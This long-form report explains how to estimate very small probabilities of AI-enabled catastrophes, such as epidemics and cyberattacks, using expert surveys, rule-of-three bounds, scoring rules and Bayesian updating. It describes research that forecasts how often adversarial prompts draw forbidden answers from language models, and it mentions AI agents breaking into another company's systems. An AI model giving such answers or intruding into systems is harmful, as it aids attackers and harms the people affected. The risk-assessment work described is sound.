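The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because language models learn from much of the same text and could easily share a mistake. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of estimates of this risk ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for language models and from 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers. Newer models' estimates were even closer together.

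The benchmarks are another weak point. Murray and colleagues had no suitable test for steps such as deceiving an employee, so they used the hacking problems there too and assumed that the two skills are correlated. They don't recommend using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and published them so that experts could see where they disagree.

### Experts on the risk of an epidemic

Cybercrime has a long record without AI, but deliberate biological attacks are much rarer, so Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) relied on direct forecasts in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities, and if governments and companies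 adopted certain safeguards.

The experts' median answers are below, with the levels they would have in the AI framework's table.

| Condition | Yearly chance | Odds | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 in 333 | LL-6 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1 in 67 | LL-7 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1 in 80 | LL-7 |
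| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1 in 250 | LL-6 |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to keep people from tricking AI models into giving dangerous answers, and a legal requirement that companies making synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these safeguards would remove almost 90% of the added risk.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. If we take the experts' answers at face value, the risk was then closer to 1.5% than 0.3%.

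A later survey suggests that when an event happens, people may not change their forecasts as they had said they would. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because these were different groups and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

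The later survey also included a question with a known answer. The nonprofit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with language models would finish the three main tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, against 6.6% for the internet-only group, a difference of about one person. After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median for the outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half didn't change their answer.

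That response could be reasonable, since an outbreak depends on much more than novices' laboratory skills and the trial tested models from mid-2025. But the forecasters had been wrong by a factor of five about something they could picture quite clearly, which is a reason to be cautious about their estimates of an event that is much harder to picture.

### A fivefold rise that a band can miss

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% crosses the 1% line between likelihood levels, so the risk level for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths (severity level HSL-4) goes from 6 to 7. If the experts' estimate had risen from 0.15% to 0.75%, the increase would also have been fivefold, but both figures are in LL-6, so the risk level would have stayed at 6.

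If the event would kill 100,000 people, that hidden rise would add 600 expected deaths a year. At the $8.7 million per death that Germany and IACS proposed for ships, preventing them would justify spending about $5.2 billion a year. A fivefold rise stays within this band, and so goes unnoticed, only if it starts between 0.1% and 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which is still LL-6. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a separate model, in which the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is nearly a sevenfold rise, but 1.0% is exactly on the boundary, so the level may not change.

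### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

Researchers can measure very small probabilities directly for one part of the problem. A developer may test a language model on 1,000 prompts and see no dangerous answers, but once the model is public it may receive billions of prompts a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to use the small test to predict what would happen at the larger scale.

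Their method depends on a language model's answers being partly random. A model may refuse the same prompt 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted answer its elicitation probability. Two prompts that both failed to produce that answer in a test may have very different elicitation probabilities, so measuring these gives far more information than counting failures.

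The worst prompt matters most, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain a worse one. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory limits the shapes that the top end of a distribution can take. Jones and colleagues assume one of these shapes, the Gumbel. It implies that −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

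The pattern is easier to see with Ritchie's scores, where 1 in 1,000 is a 3. Under the Gumbel assumption, the worst prompt's score shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third each time.

| Number of prompts | Worst prompt's score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.0 | 1 in 1 million |
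| 1,000 (measured) | 4.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who saw no failures among 1,000 prompts could therefore expect at least one of 100,000 prompts to produce the unwanted answer about once in every 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten.

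The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, even though 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually accurate to about one band but occasionally off by several, and a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

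They also forecast the chance of at least one unwanted answer across all the prompts. This is the formula for repeated tries again, but with a different probability for each prompt:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 1,000 test prompts, the average error here was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

The largest extrapolation in these tests was by a factor of about 1,000, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking would be too expensive. They also assume that real prompts resemble the test prompts. The users a developer worries about most, attackers who keep changing their approach until something works, will break that assumption.

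### From a rare output to a harm

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would give the frequency of an output, not the probability of a harm. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10 million prompts and receives a billion prompts a day. It will give about 100 such answers daily, so "the model produces a forbidden answer this year" is certain and belongs in LL-8. The harm itself could belong in almost any level, because many of the answers may be wrong, repeat what is in a library, or go to people who are only curious. A harm also requires someone with the intention and means to act.

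Most of the tests measured harm even less directly, because they measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword. Calculating that chance takes little compute, but a model could produce the keyword in a useless answer or give useful information in different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated complete answers and checked each for the keyword, and the forecasts were again accurate.

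Like a red team's success rate, the forecasts are most useful as evidence for a single step of a scenario. An assessor would still have to estimate the steps that follow.

### What developers have to report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. It is voluntary, and 13 independent experts drafted it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The underlying rules have applied since August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

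The part on severe risks, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits the developers of the most advanced models to estimating the probability and severity of each harm. Developers may give these estimates as a probability distribution, a matrix with percentages and euros, or a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high". The studies of medicine leaflets showed how differently people read words like these.

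Under the Code, developers should also use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to estimate risk. If numerical models of AI risk become established, a regulator could argue that estimates given only in words no longer meet that standard. For now, the Code's main test of whether a risk is acceptable uses tiers of model capability. Developers may also include risk estimates. They must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment and explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable.

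According to Murray and colleagues, the leading developers' safety frameworks in late 2025 similarly set thresholds for what a model can do, but not for how likely it is to cause harm. A company that finds a dangerous capability adds safeguards, but doesn't have to say whether they reduce the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 or only to 1 in 110.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), for example, researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and compared its test scores with those of other models that anyone can download. They concluded that it posed a "minimal marginal risk" beyond those models. The scores are precise, but the conclusion is in words and covers only the added risk, so a reader can't tell whether the total risk is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. One paper doesn't show what every company does, and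 companies may give regulators figures that they don't publish.

### Is 0.3% too precise?

People who prefer bands worry that readers will mistake a figure such as 0.3% for a measurement. The forecasts in Parry and colleagues' first survey justify that worry. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more. The middle half of the answers therefore covered a factor of 200, and a reader who saw only the median would not know that.

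A band would not have solved the problem, because its width is fixed. Putting the median in LL-6 implies a range from 0.1% to 1%, but the range of the middle half is 20 times as wide.

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from some attack tenfold, and the damage hardly changes, something in the model is wrong. Bands would also catch that error, since a tenfold rise is exactly one level. Numbers are needed for smaller effects, such as a doubling, which would move a harm into a new band only about 30% of the time.

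The ratio of two estimates is probably more trustworthy than either estimate alone if the same people made both. An expert who is generally too pessimistic will overestimate harm both with and without AI, so much of that error cancels out in the ratio. It doesn't cancel completely, because being asked about a new AI capability may itself lead experts to raise their estimates.

An assessor can report the number, the spread and the level together, for example "0.3% a year, with the middle half of forecasters between 0.005% and 1%; LL-6". The level is then a label for sorting risks, and a regulator can see from the spread how little the forecasters agree. The EU Code already permits this format, which takes up one line of a report.

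## Testing a very small probability for a harm that has never happened

The spread of forecasts shows how much forecasters disagree, but not which of them is right. Suppose an assessor rates a harm that has never happened at 1 in 10,000 a year. The most direct evidence for that rating would be a run of trials without the harm, and the run has to be longer than most people would expect.

### The rule of three

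Surgeons have a similar problem with complications they haven't seen yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no deaths among their patients that this didn't make an operation free of risk. They recommended a simple formula, the rule of three, for the highest risk that reasonably fits such a record:

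95% upper limit = 3/n

The formula, in which n is the number of independent trials without an event, works well when n is above about 30. It comes from setting the chance of no events in n trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the probability were any higher, at least one event would occur in n trials more than 95% of the time.

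An assessor needs 30,000 trials without an event to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. Each lower level on the AI framework's scale requires ten times as many trials as the one above it. Aviation assessors can draw on decades of flights, but a year of service from an AI model counts as only one trial of a yearly probability.

Even a correct rating would usually fail this test. If the true probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, there is only a 5% chance of seeing no events in 30,000 trials. The harm would have to be about four times rarer for the rating to have a 50% chance of passing. A clean record also sets no lower limit on the probability, which could be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20 billion after 30,000 trials without an event.

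Monitoring also has to be able to detect the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers told that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a company's monitoring catches only one case of misuse in ten, 30,000 trials with no detected misuse count as only 3,000, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000.

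The rule can mislead people who treat the limit as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance for medicines uses 3/n to choose a frequency band for side effects that nobody saw in the trials but patients reported later. If the trials had 600 patients, the limit is 1 in 200, which makes the side effect "uncommon" even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying several limits makes the overestimate worse, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Multiplying the tops of likelihood bands has the same effect.

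Knowledge from similar cases can improve the estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old dye's known risk of 0.15%. Winkler and colleagues instead started from the old dye's risk, allowed for the new dye being somewhat worse, and updated with the results from the 167 patients to get an estimate of 0.022%.

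Most of that precision came from knowledge of the old dye. Without it, they would have had to start from a distribution meant to express no knowledge. Statisticians use several of these, and after ten trials without an event, they give upper limits ranging from almost zero to 24%. An assessor of a new AI harm often has no comparable earlier case to draw on, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

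### Scoring forecasts when nothing happens

Researchers could instead score a forecaster on many different rare events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and scores closer to zero are better. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

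| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |

When nothing happens, the two forecasts differ by a millionth of a point on the Brier score and a thousandth on the log score. Forecasts of 50% and 51% for something that doesn't happen differ by 0.01 on the Brier score, ten thousand times as much. A forecaster's total therefore depends almost entirely on the ordinary questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. Predicting the rarer events perfectly would improve the average Brier score only from about 0.149 to 0.125.

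*The problem with the Brier score* shows that a forecast of zero sometimes gets a better Brier score than a sensible small probability. The worse of the two forecasts in the table can also score better. If the true probability is 1 in 3,000, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is three times too high and a forecast of 1 in a million is more than 300 times too low. But the forecast of 1 in a million has the better expected Brier score, because it is closer to the true probability in absolute terms.

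The first forecast would get the better log score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests using the Brier score only in cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. The log score is therefore the better choice for rare harms, but it separates the forecasts clearly only if the event happens. The forecaster who said 1 in a million then loses 6.9 points more than the other, and needs about 6,900 questions on which nothing happens to make up the difference.

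For this reason, *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) treats the number of extreme events, rather than the number of forecasts, as the sample size. Ten thousand questions about 1-in-10,000 events would produce a sample of about one. Scoring mistakes could easily outnumber the real events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1 to 5% for one automated way of deciding what happened. If scorers wrongly marked even 1% of the ten thousand events as having occurred, they would count about 100 false events alongside the real one.

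Judging forecasters only on the disasters that did happen doesn't help either. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) notes that this rewards exaggeration, since someone who always predicted disaster would get a perfect record. The paper uses simulated games instead. The researchers save a game at some point, ask for forecasts, and replay it from there, so they aren't limited to a single outcome. Over longer periods, the AI models underestimated extreme results by setting their upper limits too low. This method can test whether a forecaster handles small probabilities well, but not whether the forecaster knows anything about epidemics or cyberattacks.

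### Track records on other questions

If nobody can score forecasts of the harm itself, it seems natural to trust people who have been right about other things. The 2022 existential risk tournament allows a test of this, because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public.

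But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. On these questions, a formula that never predicts anything unusual scores very well until something unusual happens.

In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. The experts were closer, but the four results count as one surprise because they all reflect faster progress in AI than the forecasters expected.

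The tournament data don't support placing more trust in the experts' higher estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

AI forecasters have a similar limitation. According to *The copier line*, the institute reported in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, objected that the human scores dated from a single round in July 2024. Either way, the benchmark tests short-run questions, and so far skill at those hasn't shown whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe.

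### Why agreement isn't accuracy

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10.0%. The AI researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, and their answers varied five times as much as the models' did.

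The narrow range is less impressive because the models may not have reached their answers separately. Kauk thinks they probably repeat what people have written about AI risk, including published surveys of experts. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Companies also train their models in similar ways, which could make the answers more alike.

Averaging many estimates works well when their errors are independent, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Shared errors don't cancel. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models is only as accurate as this many independent ones:

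n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 241 models are equivalent to about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to 1.25, so asking another 240 models after the first adds almost nothing.

The 10% estimate varied somewhat with the model's price. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More expensive models are usually more capable, so they may understand the risk better, or they may have absorbed more of the same literature.

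People can also agree on a wrong answer. Biologists believed for more than 30 years that human cells had 48 chromosomes, but they have 46. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use this example in *Probing the Improbable*, where they ask how low an estimate can go before the chance of a mistake matters more than the estimate itself.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

When a report puts the probability of a disaster at 1 in a billion, it really gives the probability on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. A reader should also count the possibility that it isn't. Ord and colleagues do this with a standard formula:

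P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the harm has a 1 in 200 chance of happening if it does:

1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000 + 1/200 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/200,000

The total is 5,000 times the report's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had said 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change. On the AI framework's table, 1 in a billion is in the gap above LL-0, while 1 in 200,000 is LL-3. (In the paper's own example, both of the assumed chances are 1 in 1,000, and the total is about 1 in a million.)

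The same doubts hardly affect less extreme ratings. They would raise an estimate of 1 in 10,000 by only about 5%. The argument therefore matters most at the bottom of a likelihood scale, where an assessor claims to know that something almost certainly won't happen.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

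The theory, the model or the calculations can be flawed. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the right physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

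Particle colliders were the paper's main case. Some people feared that a collider in the US would produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth. A 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion a year, but its argument had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started, two researchers found a gap in the argument. Earlier work had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The researchers' corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a larger danger.

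### Replies to the argument

If the reasoning behind an estimate of 1 in a billion is wrong, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because almost every other probability is higher. A mistake could just as easily make an estimate of 30% too high as too low.

The other assumption, a 1 in 200 chance of harm if the analysis is flawed, is the weak point. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use for it. A reader who chose 1 in a million instead would get a total of 1 in 500 million.

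Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, similarly argues that anyone can invent a story about the distant future with enormous stakes, and that most such stories must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. Thorstad would give less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and wants a real argument before anyone assigns 1% to an initially implausible claim. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that the carols are far less credible than the claims under dispute.

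A sensible starting point for the missing number is the probability a well-informed person would have given before reading the analysis. For the carols that is practically zero, so a mistake in a proof that they won't happen is no cause for worry. For an epidemic started with AI's help, 1 in 200 over some period would not be absurd, because dangerous pathogens are known and people have tried to use them. The argument is therefore much stronger for harms with a plausible mechanism.

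Any analysis might be flawed, but a second, independent one reduces the doubt. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both do is 1 in a million. With the same 1 in 200 chance of harm if the analyses are flawed, flaws contribute 1 in 200 million to the probability of harm. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes used three arguments in this way, each of which mattered only if the ones before it failed. The chances can't be multiplied like this if the analyses share an assumption, because one mistake could then undermine both.

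According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of that study's two authors later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. When a probability is that small, a reader can ignore the number and ask only how likely the arguments behind it are to be wrong.

Small probabilities can be reliable. Ord and colleagues point out that running a lottery depends on getting them right. People can trust the odds of the UK Lotto because the mechanism is simple and the organisers draw the balls in public. An AI system used by millions of people has no such simple mechanism.

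Critics also worried that the argument would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper, concluding that even if there is a 90% chance they are wrong, a report's estimate of 1 in a billion should still rise to about 1 in 10 million.

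### The half-seen die

All of these calculations end in a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) considers a single probability the wrong way to express what people know about AI catastrophes. The paper starts with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

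The chance of rolling a star can reasonably be estimated in three ways. One of the three visible sides has a star, so the probability could be 1/3. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, which gives 1/6. Four of the six sides could have a star, since the three hidden sides might, which gives 4/6. Lohn calls the second number "Belief", the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The third is "Plausibility", which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome from 1, and the difference between the two is ignorance.

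For a catastrophe, an expert's view becomes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two:

probability = C / (C + N)

A forecast of 25% could therefore come from C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, or from C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and 0.996 ignorance. In the second case, Plausibility is 99.7% but there is almost no evidence for a catastrophe. A government might reasonably prepare for the catastrophe if an expert gave the first set of values, but pay for research if an expert gave the second.

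The same approach would often give several likelihood levels instead of one. Suppose an assessor's numbers for a harm are C = 0.0002, N = 0.9498 and ignorance = 0.05. Belief is 1 in 5,000 (LL-5) and Plausibility is about 1 in 20 (LL-7). For a harm that would kill at least 40,000 people, the risk level would range from 5 to 7. The single probability is 1 in 4,750, so a form that records only one probability would show LL-5 and a risk level of 5.

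This format would stop a poorly understood harm from looking like a well-understood one. But for many AI harms that have never happened, Belief would be close to zero and Plausibility close to 1, so the range would cover the whole table. Assessors could no longer rank these harms, and if they always used the upper value, every unfamiliar harm would go to the top.

Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, particularly after an analyst combines experts who disagree. In the paper's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on how the analyst assigns the rest of each expert's certainty and on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

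| The remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Two experts who both say "15 or 20%" can produce a combined Belief of 3% or 32%, which are in different levels. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and adds that experts have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities. In practice, the paper recommends only that officials keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Those two questions would fit easily on a risk assessment form.

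Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, have a different objection to single probabilities. A forecaster can be right about how often epidemics kill at least 100,000 people and still know nothing about how many they kill. If K is that threshold and P(x) is the chance of more than x deaths, the expected deaths from such events are:

K × P(K) + the sum of P(x) over every death toll above K

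For some harms the second part is far larger. If a death toll 100 times as high were only one-tenth as likely, all the way up to the world's population, the average epidemic above the threshold would kill about 56 million people, more than 500 times the threshold itself. Taleb and colleagues believe that pandemics have tails at least roughly this heavy. Assessors can limit the problem by giving each severity level its own likelihood, though the AI framework's levels are still very wide.

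*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues for keeping such forecasts out of policy altogether. But governments cannot avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that in such cases there is no alternative to rough, disputed probabilities from experts. The engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large trials to rely on.

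### After the first event

If the harm does happen, Bayes' rule shows how much the rating should change. In the earlier example, an analysis said 1 in a billion, but allowing for a possible flaw made the total 1 in 200,000. Taking these as yearly probabilities, the chance that the analysis was flawed, given that the harm has now happened, is:

P(flawed | harm) = P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed) / P(harm)
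= (1/200 × 1/1,000) / (1/200,000 + 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 99.98%

A flaw that seemed very unlikely now almost certainly exists. Unless someone removes the cause, the chance of harm in the following year is about 1 in 200, a thousand times higher than before and three levels up the table.

Ratings that rest on a lot of evidence should move less. Winkler and colleagues express an assessor's knowledge as if it came from having seen *a* events in *m* trials, which gives an estimate of *a*/*m*. After *r* events in *n* more trials, the estimate becomes:

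(a + r) / (m + n)

All four assessors below start at 1 in 10,000, and then the harm happens in the very next trial.

| Evidence behind the rating | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 50 trials | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 51 |
| Worth 1,000 trials | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910 |
| Worth 10,000 trials | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Worth 100,000 trials | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 |

The assessor with 100,000 trials has already seen ten events and learns little from one more. Ratings of new AI harms are usually more like the first row. An assessor who gave a tiny probability to AI agents breaking into another company's systems, mainly because it had never happened, should have raised that probability by several levels after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

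The number in the last column is also a good test of how seriously an assessor takes a rating. An assessor who says 1 in 10,000 but would switch to 1 in 50 after a single event has only weak evidence for the first figure, and could write both figures on the form before any event occurs.

A first report may also be a false alarm. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 negative results. The disorder affects only 1 baby in 250,000. *The First Positive* (2000) shows why the test's record of no false alarms was not enough to conclude that she was ill. If the test gives a false alarm for just 1 healthy baby in 13,000, the chance that a baby who tests positive is ill is 4.9%, compared with 100% if it never gives false alarms.

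Here the rule of three, which is supposed to be cautious, would have been falsely reassuring. Its upper limit for the false-alarm rate, 3 in 13,000, gives a chance of illness below 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead used their best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, and got 5.3%.

The same calculation applies to the first report that AI has enabled a particular harm. If the harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, and a mistaken report of it has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in that year, the first report has only about a 1% chance of being true. So investigators need to find out what happened before assessors change the rating.
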